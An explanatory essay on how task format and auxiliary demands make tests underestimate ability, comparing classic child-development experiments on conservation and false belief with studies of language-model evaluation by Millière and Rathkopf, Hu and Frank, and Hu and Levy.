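# How task format changes measured ability, and how evaluations come to underestimate it

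## What a failed test does and does not show

A test score depends on the skill being tested and on how the questions are asked, which answers count, and what help the test-taker may use. Changing the format can change the score a lot even when the skill stays the same. People who test AI systems now face this problem, which developmental psychologists have worked on for decades because young children fail many tasks for reasons that have little to do with what they know.

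*Study in India shows kids use different math skills*, from MIT News, describes experiments on arithmetic among children who work in Indian markets, run by the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo and five colleagues. In Kolkata, the researchers posed as shoppers and bought vegetables from 201 working children. A typical purchase was 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15 rupees a kilo. The children had to work out the total (37 rupees) and the change from a 200-rupee note (163 rupees). By the second try, they got such sums right 95 to 98% of the time. They then took a standardised national mathematics test, on which only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number. A teacher who saw only the written test results would conclude that most of them were weak at arithmetic.

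The comparison is slightly imprecise, since the written sums differed from those at the stall and a second try was allowed at the stall. An older study, *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985; translated 2024), kept the numbers and operations the same. Young vendors in Recife, Brazil, still did better on problems from real commerce than on school word problems or bare sums.

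Delhi schoolchildren with no market job showed the reverse pattern. 96% solved typical problems with pencil, paper, unlimited time and one chance to correct themselves, compared with 60% in a make-believe market. Banerjee considers the drop a real gap and says the pupils had learned a procedure without understanding it. So when someone passes in one format and fails in another, we can't tell from the two scores alone whether the harder format hid a skill or the skill was weaker than the pass suggested.

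### Competence and performance

The usual terms for this distinction come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) points out that a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Similarly, a listener who loses track of a sentence with several nested clauses knows the grammar but has run out of memory. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, however, does not know the language.

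Infants drop their toys with no apparent thought for gravity, which could mean that they don't expect unsupported things to fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. To find out which, experimenters showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. Looking time is indirect evidence, and inferring knowledge from it takes a further step, but the result doesn't depend on how well infants control their hands.

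Firestone's complaint is that researchers who compared people with machines had skipped this kind of check. Image-recognition networks make mistakes that look absurd to people, and many researchers took the mistakes as proof that the networks process images in a wholly different way. He collects three experiments in which the difference shrank once the conditions were fairer:

- Tiny alterations to a picture, too small for people to see, can make a network call a cat a dog. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues looked for alterations that would still fool networks after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. Those alterations made the cat look doglike to people as well, and people who saw the picture briefly called it a dog.
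- Networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". A network of this type has to pick from a fixed list and cannot answer that the picture shows nothing. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice, and their picks agreed with the network's more often than chance would produce.
- People recognise an object in a shrinking fragment of a photograph until some critical size, where their accuracy collapses; networks seemed to decline gradually. But the fragments came from experiments on people. Christina Funke and colleagues used fragments that suited the networks instead, and found the same sudden collapse.

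Some differences remain even after these corrections. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but their vocal tract might be the only obstacle, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its syntax. Firestone also cites a test of nine image networks on simple line drawings. The networks could learn whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Memory, eyesight and a restricted list of answers could not explain that result. Firestone allows that another test might still reveal the ability, and the finding concerns network designs from before 2020. Still, a failure is stronger evidence that an ability is missing when the tester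 has already ruled out more of the other explanations.

### Two ways to misjudge a language model

Most AI systems under dispute today are language models. A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word from the words before it (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A prompt is the text a user or tester gives the model to respond to. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples, for instance to make it better at one kind of task. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and acting on the results. Its scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that makes this possible by supplying the tools, a memory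 and a working loop.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition avoids speaking of what the system "knows", which may sound odd. People who test AI usually speak of capability, by which they mean nearly the same thing, what a test-taker can do under suitable conditions. Testers can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from performance, which is what the test-taker does on a particular test, as scored.

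A student can pass an exam without the skill by cheating, or fail it despite having the skill because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf therefore call both success and failure "defeasible" evidence, meaning evidence that further facts can overturn. They argue that researchers on language models guard almost exclusively against misleading successes. When a model does well, critics ask whether it memorised the answers or found a shortcut, but when it does badly, they tend to take the failure at face value. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a respectable wish not to credit machines with human qualities on thin evidence, but they still consider it a bias.

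They give no count of papers, so the charge rests on their reading of the field. Buckner (2019) had made a related complaint in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics scrutinized AI systems' scores with suspicion but did very little to question the human standard used for comparison.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest several things that could affect a machine's performance as nerves affect a person's, and one is too little computation. They describe an experimental model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the tester allows. One question asked what was too big in a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars, where the writer "had to get larger jars". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", which is wrong, but with more repetitions the same model settled on "glow sticks" for the same question.

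Interference may also explain a failed test. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) and examined its inner workings. The network had already formed a general method for such sums, but answers it had memorised earlier were still causing errors on new ones. Test scores could not have revealed this, so Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside the model the most direct way to check whether something other than a missing skill caused a failure, though most testers have only the model's answers.

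### Difficulty and task demand

A tester who sees only answers has to be careful about what makes a task hard. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) use arithmetic to distinguish the difficulty of a test from its task demands. Larger numbers or a wider range of operations make the test more difficult because they require more of the skill itself. Turning a sum into a word problem changes the task demands, because the test-taker must also understand a story, even though the sum is the same. Other demands include remembering several pieces of information and holding back a tempting answer. Hu and Frank add that a test with fewer demands is a purer measure of the skill and not necessarily a more lenient one.

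Researchers can disagree about whether a failed test shows that a model lacks the ability being tested or that the task demanded some other skill. Language models do well on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models failed because a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb's group, and note that people find this easier because they can look back at the printed alphabet. But anyone who thinks that keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy will see the shuffled alphabet as a harder test of the same skill.

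A simple formula makes the distinction exact. It extends a standard model from educational testing with a term for demand:

P(success) = logistic(ability − difficulty − demand), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Zero gives 50%, positive numbers give more, and negative numbers give less. If a test-taker's ability exceeds the task's difficulty by 2 and there is no demand, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. A demand of 3 lowers the total to −1 and the chance of success to 27%, so the test-taker will probably fail even though ability and difficulty haven't changed.

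The same demand lowers people's success rates by different numbers of percentage points, depending on their ability. Someone whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 6 drops only from 99.8% to 95.3%. In log odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the loss is 3 at every ability level. Hu and Frank use log odds to measure the demand gap, the difference in performance between a low-demand and a high-demand test of the same skill.

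A score of 27% by itself fits two stories equally well: an able test-taker under a demand of 3, or one whose ability falls short of the difficulty by 1 and who faces no demand at all. More results on the same task will not separate them. A difficulty ladder helps. This is a series of tasks on one skill, ordered from easy to hard, in which each level is a rung. For an invented test-taker with an ability of 5, the formula gives these chances of success:

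| Difficulty of the rung | No demand | Demand of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 5 | 50% | 5% |
| 7 | 12% | 1% |

Success falls to 50% at a difficulty of 5 in the format with no demand, and at 2 in the demanding format. A tester who saw only the demanding format's results would put the ability at 2, three points too low. Success at the lowest difficulty proves only that the demanding format doesn't make success impossible; the format may still lower the success rate. Testers can detect this effect only by running both formats at the same difficulty levels. It is clearest at the middle levels, because near the top both formats produce mostly failures.

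In the formula, demand can only lower a score, but some real formats raise it. Hu and Frank note that a familiar setting can make a sum easier, as the vegetable stall apparently did for the children of Kolkata. A choice between two answers lets a guesser with no skill score 50%, whereas the formula predicts a score near zero. The formula is therefore a good guide to how capable test-takers can fail, but it doesn't explain passes that come from the format rather than from ability. It also treats demand as a fixed property of the test, when demand depends on who is taking it. Pencil and paper helped the Delhi pupils much more than the market children, and counting is harder for a language model than for a person. Demand also often rises with difficulty, since a harder sum usually takes longer to write out.

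### Which mistake costs more

Hu and Frank warn that it can be dangerous to claim too much for language models and also to claim too little. Which error is worse depends on the decision the test informs. An evaluator who must rule out a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, cares most about underestimation. Suppose that a model succeeds in 27% of attempts in the evaluator's format but would succeed in 88% with the task demand removed. The evaluator would report that the model is weak, but somebody with better tools or more patience could remove the demand and get the higher success rate. Such evaluators therefore work at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance, and some have written rules for it. They can also give successes more weight than failures, because one success without a leaked answer or lucky guess shows that the ability exists,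 while even after many failures a better attempt might have worked.

A hospital that wants to certify a model for reading patient records worries instead that a test will overstate the model's ability. The model may score high because it saw the test questions in training, or because the test records are tidier than any a ward produces. The test should include long files, bad abbreviations and vague requests, because the model will face them every working day. If the model misreads a dose because of a confusing form, the hospital has to count that as a failure, even if the model could have read the dose correctly on a cleaner form.

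## Young children: number conservation and false belief

Psychologists have argued for decades over two tests that most young children fail. In the number conservation test, children must say whether the number of objects stays the same when someone rearranges them. In the false belief test, they must predict what a person who believes something untrue will do. For both tests, researchers built an easier version that more young children passed, and other researchers replied that children could pass it without having the skill it was meant to test.

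### Counters and a naughty bear

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. To test conservation of number, an experimenter sets out two equally long rows of counters, with each counter opposite one in the other row, and asks whether one row has more or both have the same number. The child says they are the same. While the child watches, the experimenter spreads one row out or pushes it together, then asks again. Young children now tend to say that the longer row has more. According to *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*, Piaget concluded that preschool children judge quantity by how it looks and do not understand until six or seven that rearranging things leaves their number unchanged.

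The first question is a useful check, because a child who answers it correctly can evidently compare two rows and knows what "more" and "the same" mean. JoVE, a video journal of laboratory methods, advises researchers to leave out any child who gets it wrong. But the check can't show what the child thinks the second question is about.

In the mid-1970s James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson changed only the reason the counters moved. In the version that JoVE demonstrates, the experimenter introduces a teddy bear that sometimes escapes from its box and spoils the game. The child agrees that the rows are equal. Then the experimenter cries out that the bear has got loose, and uses its paws to push one row together. The child puts the bear back in its box and hears the same question again in the same words. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* points out that the structure of the task hasn't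 changed.

McGarrigle and Donaldson tested 80 children aged about four to six. Save My Exams' *Development of Conservation*, a revision guide for schools, reports 62% correct after the bear's accident and 16% after a deliberate change. In log odds, the demand gap is a little over 2. With three possible answers, a child guessing at random would be right a third of the time, so 16% means that the deliberate version led children towards a wrong answer. JoVE reports a similar difference, 62% against 12%, from a demonstration with 20 children, though the sample is tiny and the figures combine the counters with a similar task about the length of two strings.

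JoVE's explanation is that children reason about why the adult is asking. The adult has deliberately rearranged the counters and then repeats a question the child has just answered, so the child may suppose she is now asking about what she changed, the length of the row. When the bear messes up the counters, the change seems unintended, and the child keeps answering the original question.

The bear removes the deliberate act but not the repeated question, which is the other part of this explanation. Rose and Blank (1974) asked the question only once, after the change, and six-year-olds did better, according to a teaching article by ShortCutsTV (2017). Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant (1984) followed this up with 252 children aged five to eight, who each made 12 judgements about counters, clay and liquid. Five-year-olds averaged 8.5 errors when asked twice and 7.3 when asked once. By the age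 of eight, children made fewer than two errors in either version. The repeated question therefore misleads some children, but it accounts for only a small part of the five-year-olds' failures.

Samuel and Bryant also had a third group, a control, who saw only the final arrangement and answered one question about it. These children did no better than those who were asked the question twice, and the older ones did worse. If the one-question version had been easier merely because one question is less confusing than two, the control group should have benefited as well. The children who did better must have carried forward what they saw before the change, which is what conservation means.

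The bear experiment needs a control of this kind because the right answer in both versions is always "the same". Chris Moore and Douglas Frye objected in 1986 that the bear distracts children. A child who watches the bear and hardly notices the counters can pass by repeating her first answer. If the objection is right, she would also say "the same" after the bear had taken a counter. Some children may also pass by counting, since each row in JoVE's version has only four counters, although counting doesn't help with the strings.

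The low score in Piaget's version is therefore poor evidence that a particular child doesn't understand conservation, but the 62% may overstate children's understanding. Even with the bear, more than a third of the answers in JoVE's demonstration were wrong. JoVE adds that Piaget's broader claim, that children's reasoning changes as they grow, still has ample support. Samuel and Bryant's results fit this claim, since older children made fewer errors however the question was asked.

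### Where will Sally look?

The second test also requires the child to work out what an adult wants to know. In the usual story, Sally hides a marble in one of two containers and leaves. While she is away, another character, Anne, moves it to the other container. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the first container, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there.

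Children of about four and older usually answer the false-belief question correctly. Well over half the time, younger children point to the container that holds the marble now. Guessing would give a score of 50%, so their lower score shows that something makes them favour the wrong container.

*Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task* (Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon, 2016) sets out two explanations for why young children fail the test. One is that children's understanding of belief changes fundamentally at around four, and before then they have at most a minimal form of it. The other is that much younger children already understand false beliefs, but the test makes too many other demands on them. Hearing the question makes them think of the marble's real location, and they struggle to hold back that answer because their inhibitory control, the ability to suppress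 a tempting response, is immature.

One way to reduce this demand is to have Anne take the marble to an unknown place, so that the child knows of no real location to point to. Earlier researchers had tried this and found that children of three and a half to four often succeeded, but the success rate of three-year-olds and younger children rose only to about 50%. This supported the view that a fundamental change happens at four. With the temptation mostly gone, the younger children seemed to be guessing, as one would expect if they had no understanding of false belief.

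Setoh and colleagues thought there might be another reason for the guessing. Even in the easier story, a toddler has to keep Sally's belief in mind, interpret a question, choose a response and suppress any remaining temptation. The toddler might manage each of these separately but be overwhelmed by doing them all at once. If so, making it easier to produce an answer might free enough attention for the rest.

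### Two practice questions

To test this, the researchers read a picture book to 32 toddlers with an average age of just under 32 months. Each sat on a parent's lap, and the parent kept silent with eyes closed. In the story, a girl called Emma finds an apple in one of two containers, a bowl or a box, and moves it to the other. While she is out playing, her brother finds the apple and takes it away. Emma then comes back to look for it. The experimenter showed the toddlers pictures of the two containers and asked where Emma would look.

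Twice during the story, the experimenter had stopped for practice. She showed pictures of an apple and a banana and asked, "Where is Emma's apple?" Later she showed pictures of a frisbee and a ball and asked where Emma's ball was. These questions, which didn't involve beliefs, let the toddlers practise understanding a "where" question and pointing to one of two pictures. They also taught the toddlers that a page with two pictures meant a question was coming.

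Of the 32 toddlers, 25 pointed to the container where Emma had left the apple. If all had been guessing, a score that high would occur about once in a thousand tries. The researchers then weakened the practice in various ways. In a last experiment, they kept the full practice but had the brother move the apple to the other container instead of taking it away.

| Practice during the story | What happens to the apple | Correct answers |
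|---|---|---|
| Two questions, two pictures each | Brother takes it away | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Two questions, one picture each | Brother takes it away | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| One question | Brother takes it away | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| No questions | Brother takes it away | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Two questions, two pictures each | Brother moves it to the other container | 7 of 32 (22%) |

The three middle results are consistent with guessing. In the last row, the toddlers again scored below chance, as in the standard test. Setoh and colleagues conclude that toddlers understand false beliefs and can show it when resisting the tempting answer and producing a response are both easy enough. In a further study, still under way at the time, the practice did not help if the experimenter asked "Which one is Emma's apple?" instead of a "Where" question, a difference that is trivial for an adult.

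Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look in the table. The difference between 25 and 19 correct out of 32 could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, which compares small groups, gives p = 0.18, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up about 18% of the time even if the change in practice made no difference. Two results don't necessarily differ from each other just because one is better than guessing and the other isn't. The evidence is better for the younger half of the toddlers, aged about 30 months. With two pictures in each practice question, 13 of 16 succeeded, compared with 6 of 16 with one picture (p = 0.03 on the same test). The claim that a single practice question wasn't enough for the older half is also weak, because it rests on another comparison of 25 with 19 out of 32.

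The researchers also left out 29 toddlers, 24 of them because they didn't point during the practice or at the test question and so couldn't be scored. The 78% therefore covers only toddlers who could answer by pointing. Pointing in reply to a question is one of the demands at issue, and some of the 24 may have found it hardest.

### Emma's belief or the apple's last place

Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017), in *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?*, made two main objections. The first concerns the last row of the table. If answering the question and resisting temptation both hold toddlers back, practice with answering should help at least a little in the standard story, but toddlers with full practice still scored below chance. The critics add that Setoh and colleagues could have counted any result in that experiment as support, because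 they would also have taken an improvement as proof that practice matters.

Scott, Setoh and Baillargeon (2017), in *Reply to Rubio-Fernández et al*, answered that they had never predicted such an improvement. They argue that a child can fail because one of the processes a task requires is too hard for her, or because all of them together are too much. In the standard story, the temptation is too strong for a toddler to resist, so help with the other processes makes no difference. They also cite an earlier study in which three-year-olds heard several "where" questions first and still scored below chance.

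Under the simple formula in which task demands add up, the critics would be right, since removing any part of the total demand always raises the chance of success. Scott and colleagues have in mind something more like a barrier, where easing some demands doesn't help children succeed while another still blocks them. That idea is reasonable, and it could have been refuted if toddlers had beaten chance in the standard story. But the last experiment had no group without practice, so a rise from, say, 10% to 22% would have gone unnoticed.

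The second objection is more damaging. When the brother takes the apple away, the last container that held it is also the one where Emma thinks it is. A toddler who has just answered two factual questions about where things are might point there without thinking about Emma. The results of the first and final experiments closely fit this explanation. In the first, 25 of 32 toddlers pointed to the apple's last place in the story, which was the correct answer. In the final experiment, the apple ended up in the other container, and 25 of 32 again pointed to its last place, even though this was now the wrong answer.

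Scott and colleagues reply that if toddlers were following this rule, it is unclear why the younger ones would use it after practice with two pictures but not after practice with one. This is a fair point, but the rule could still explain the result. If choosing between two pictures is hard for a toddler, practice at choosing should help her act on whatever she has in mind, whether that is Emma's belief or the apple's last place. The difference between the kinds of practice shows that answering is a real demand, but not what the toddlers were answering about.

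German researchers later gave the same test, with translated names and one bucket, to a larger group. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, report that 68% of the 111 children who had got the practice questions right also answered the test question correctly at 36 months. Guessing would produce a score this high less than once in a thousand tries. An independent laboratory has therefore seen children of this age succeed on the easier version. However, the children were about four months older on average than those in Setoh's first experiment, and no comparison group had less practice, so the result is better evidence that children this age can succeed than of why they do. The right answer was also, again, the last place the apple had been.

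### Tests that ask no question

The case for early understanding also rests on tests in which nobody asks the child anything, and the researcher observes where the child looks or what the child does. In the main part of their study, Kaltefleiter and colleagues tried to replicate one of these tests with 185 children at 27, 36 and 52 months, though not every child took part at every age.

The children watched short films in which a mouse ran through a forked tunnel into one of two boxes while a second animal looked on. In the practice films, the second animal went after the mouse, so the children learned what it wanted. In the test films, the mouse switched boxes and then left the scene while the second animal was away. When the second animal came back and entered the tunnel, an eye tracker recorded which exit the child looked at, which suggested where the child expected the animal to come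 out.

In one kind of test film, the animal saw the mouse switch boxes, so it should look in the second box. In the other, the animal left before the switch, so it should look in the first. An earlier study had found that three- and four-year-olds looked to the correct side slightly more often than not, with an average score of 54% across both kinds of film. That study had only 26 and 31 children in the two age groups. In the larger study, the average was 50 or 51% at every age.

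The two kinds of film produced opposite results. At 27 months, children scored 60% when the animal had seen the switch and 42% when it hadn't; at 52 months, they scored 55% and 45%. In both films, the children tended to look at the last place the mouse had been. If the researchers had used only the film in which the animal saw the switch, they would have reported early understanding of false belief at all three ages. Setoh's test has the same weakness as that film, because the last place the object had been is also where the character believes it is.

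The failure on the second kind is hard to interpret too. Kaltefleiter and colleagues note that it gives children more to remember, since they have to keep track of a move that the animal missed. And by 52 months, many of these children understood false beliefs by the ordinary standard. The 57 who took two spoken tests averaged 1.35 correct out of 2. They still looked toward the wrong exit more often than not. Other researchers had earlier tried to replicate four looking tests with adults, and all four replications failed. Adults know that people can be mistaken, so that result counts against the tests and makes a toddler's failure on one weak evidence that she lacks the skill.

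Kaltefleiter and colleagues found one sign that the first kind of film measures more than a habit of looking at the last place. At 52 months, children who did well on it also tended to do better on the spoken tests, where that habit wouldn't help. The correlation was modest (0.29), and there was none for the second kind of film.

Tests based on action have had similar problems. In *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task*, Lydia Wenzel and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat a well-known experiment in which 17-month-olds seemed to use a speaker's false belief to work out which of two hidden toys she meant. Adults showed the expected pattern, but toddlers and older children did not. The researchers suspect that the task underestimates what children understand, although its inventors intended it to be easier than the spoken test.

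Scott and Roby (2015), in *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task*, report that three-year-olds' results depend on a test's processing demands even when nobody asks them a direct question. This helps to explain why the looking studies disagree, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can attribute every failure to some remaining demand. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which demand will cause children to fail and how low it must be for them to pass.

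### When older children pass for the wrong reason

The standard test can also overestimate what children understand. In *True or False: Do 5-Year-Olds Understand Belief?*, William Fabricius and colleagues (2010) gave children stories in which the character has a true belief about where the object is. This ought to be easier than the Sally story, and three-year-olds got it right. But many four- and five-year-olds, the age at which children pass the standard test, wrongly said that the character would look in the empty place, while older children answered correctly.

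Fabricius and colleagues think that four- and five-year-olds follow a rough rule that someone who can't see a thing doesn't know where it is, and someone who doesn't know will get it wrong. The Sally story has only two containers, so a child who expects Sally to look in the wrong one gives the correct answer. The child could therefore pass the standard test without any idea that Sally believes something in particular. On this account, most children reason about beliefs only after the age of six, and the standard test overestimates younger children.

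Other researchers, including Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy, think children fail because the question is strange. If Sally knows where her marble is, asking where she will look seems pointless, and a five-year-old may suspect a trick. In their experiments, children did much better on true-belief stories when the question made more sense. The bear's effect has a similar explanation, except that here a child has to be fairly sophisticated to be misled by a question that is too easy. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* argues more generally that how a child interprets the question depends partly on what she thinks the conversation is for.

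### Checking that an easier test is still the same test

In all these disputes, someone has found a simple rule that gives the right answer without the skill. Testing more children, or giving them more practice, won't show whether they are using the rule or the skill as long as both lead to the same answer. Researchers need trials in which the two lead to different answers.

The bear should therefore sometimes take away a counter. A child who understands conservation will say "the same" when the bear has only pushed a row together and notice the difference when a counter is gone, while a distracted child will say "the same" both times. Another way is to keep the easier format but withhold the information the skill depends on, as Samuel and Bryant did with their third group. If scores stay high, the children never needed that information.

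Setoh's test could be checked with three stories that keep the same practice questions. In all three, the apple is gone by the time Emma returns, so the toddler doesn't know where it is and doesn't have to resist choosing that location.

| Story | Where Emma thinks the apple is | Where the apple last was | Where Emma last put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma puts the apple in the box and leaves. Her brother takes it away. | Box | Box | Box |
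| Emma puts it in the bowl and leaves. Her brother moves it to the box, then takes it away. | Bowl | Box | Bowl |
| Emma puts it in the bowl and watches her brother move it to the box. She leaves, and he takes it away. | Box | Box | Bowl |

The first story is essentially the one Setoh and colleagues used, and every rule in the table gives the right answer for it. Only a child who keeps track of what Emma saw will pass all three stories. The second and third stories differ only in when Emma leaves, so length can't explain why a child passes one and fails the other.

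How toddlers fail the second story would also matter. If most point to the box, they are following the apple or have lost track of when Emma left. Researchers could ask a separate group whether she saw the move to help tell which. An even split between bowl and box would leave the dispute open, because the toddlers may be guessing at a story that is too hard for them, or they may have a partial understanding that shows only with more help. A clear majority for the bowl, from toddlers who also choose the box in the third story, would be hard to explain unless they were thinking about what Emma believes.

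## Language models asked the same thing in different forms

In Setoh's experiments, toddlers did better when answering was easier, and the form of the practice seemed to matter most for the younger ones. Hu and Frank looked for a similar pattern in language models, using small or partly trained models in place of younger children. A weak model that simply lacks a skill should do badly however the tester asks, but if the demands of the task hide the skill, raising those demands should lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. Hu and Frank use size and training as rough stand-ins for the resources that help a test-taker cope with demands, and don't claim that a small model resembles a child.

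Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinarily, the software picks one of these tokens and shows the user only that one. With an open model, which anyone can download and run, testers can also read the probabilities, which they can't do with a child.

### Four skills, two ways of testing each

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models from five families: Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral. The models had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All were base models, trained to predict text but not fine-tuned to follow instructions or answer questions.

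For two of the skills, the researchers compared writing an answer with choosing one. In the analogical reasoning test, the model saw a grid of nine groups of three digits with the last group missing. The bottom row of one grid began 1 2 2, then 5 2 7, and the rows above showed that the next group must be 8 2 3. The researchers either had the model write the missing digits or took its choice to be the listed answer it gave the highest probability.

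The second skill, reflective reasoning, is the ability to resist an answer that comes to mind at once. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The model either wrote an answer, which the researchers classified by hand, or "chose" between the right answer and the tempting one.

Writing an answer and choosing one depend on the same probabilities, but a model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the correct answer is $1.50, and a model gives it a probability of 4%, $3 a probability of 3% and $13 a probability of 20%. The model will choose correctly between $1.50 and $3, because 4% is more than 3%, but when it writes its own answer, it will write $13 five times as often as $1.50.

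For the other two skills, the researchers compared asking a model about language with measuring the probabilities it assigns. They tested word prediction on passages whose last word depends on the whole text. In the easier format, they measured the probability of the right word directly after the passage. In the harder format, they put the passage inside a question asking which word was most likely to come next, and measured the probability of the same word as the answer. For grammar, they used sentence pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". A model passed the easier format if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. In the harder format, it was asked which sentence was more grammatical and had to answer 1 or 2.

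| Skill | Harder format | Easier format | Does the demand gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the digits | Choose among answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer | Choose between two answers | Not significantly |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about the next word | Probability of the word | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Grammar | Say which sentence is better | Probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

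The p-values come from interaction tests, which check whether the effect of format depends on model size. The grammar result is weak because it only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05 and would miss it after a correction for running four tests.

The Pythia models were an exception, with a roughly constant gap at every size on at least three of the four skills. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because they were trained on about a tenth as much text as the other families. The OLMo models didn't show the pattern on grammar either. Neither family scored noticeably above chance on grammar when asked which sentence was better, so it was hard to tell whether larger models handled the question more easily.

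In reflective reasoning, the gap tended to shrink too, but results from the easier format are hard to trust. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. Small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but mostly favoured odd answers that were neither, like the invented model that would write $13. A small model could therefore beat a large one at choosing between the right and tempting answers because it lacked the large model's strong preference for the tempting one, even if it was no better at working out the price of a coat.

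Hu and Frank also followed a single model, OLMo 7B, through ten checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training. They tested analogies and word prediction, leaving out the other two skills because even the finished model did poorly on them in the harder format. For both tested skills, performance became good earlier in the easier format (p = 0.008 and p < 0.0001 for the interaction). In word prediction, the probability of the right last word soon levelled off at a high value when the researchers measured it directly, but kept rising when they asked the model about the word. A tester who only asked would therefore conclude that the skill emerged later than one who measured the probabilities would.

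### Why a shrinking gap can mislead

Hu and Frank measure the gap in log odds for the three skills with right and wrong answers. They don't say why, but percentages could mislead here. If a task demand lowered every model's log odds by 3, a weak model would drop 61 percentage points (from 88% to 27%) and a strong one only 11 (from 99% to 88%). A graph of percentages would show a shrinking gap even though strong models coped no better with the demand. A shrinking gap in log odds is better evidence that the demand affects stronger models less.

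Log odds don't remove the effect of guessing, though. A model with no skill might write the right answer 1% of the time and pick it 50% of the time when given two choices, a gap of 4.6 in log odds. A capable model that scores 80% when writing and 95% when choosing has a gap of only 1.6. The unskilled model has the larger gap, even though it has no hidden skill for the easier format to reveal. The gap also becomes infinite when one of the two scores is 0 or 100%. This happened with Pythia 1B in reflective reasoning, and Hu and Frank had to leave that result off the graph.

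This objection applies to the comparisons between writing and choosing, but not to word prediction, where both formats measure the probability of the same word and guessing doesn't help in either. The effect of format on word prediction also clearly varied with model size and training, so this task is the paper's best evidence that a demanding question hides more of a weak model's ability than a strong one's. The finding is about how a question is asked, and doesn't show that stronger models also depend less on their scaffolds.

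### Do language models know grammar?

Linguists often study grammar by asking people whether a sentence sounds right. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, such questions about rare constructions and concluded that it had "a critical lack of understanding even of high-frequency words". In another study, Dentella and colleagues reported that three models judged sentences inaccurately, gave unstable answers and were biased towards saying yes.

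Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that asking a model to judge sentences tests both whether it can distinguish good sentences from bad ones and whether it can report the distinction. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The same model may still answer wrongly when those words appear inside a question about which word comes next.

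They tried both methods on six models: three from OpenAI and three sizes of Google's Flan-T5. One task was to complete sentences, including some from news stories published after the models were trained. Another tested whether the models preferred "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". Two more tested syntax. Reading off the probabilities nearly always gave the best scores, though a few models did as well or better with some of the questions. The further a task and its wording were from predicting the next word, the less the model's answers agreed with its probabilities.

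Models also scored higher when they saw the good and bad versions of a sentence side by side than when they were asked whether a single sentence was good English. A bias towards yes would explain part of this difference. A model that always says yes gets every bad sentence wrong, but this bias can't affect a choice between sentence 1 and sentence 2.

In 2024 Jennifer Hu, Roger Levy and three colleagues replied to Dentella's study of the three models. They turned its materials into minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature under test, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Hu and Frank, who reused these pairs, say the method revealed knowledge that direct questions had masked.

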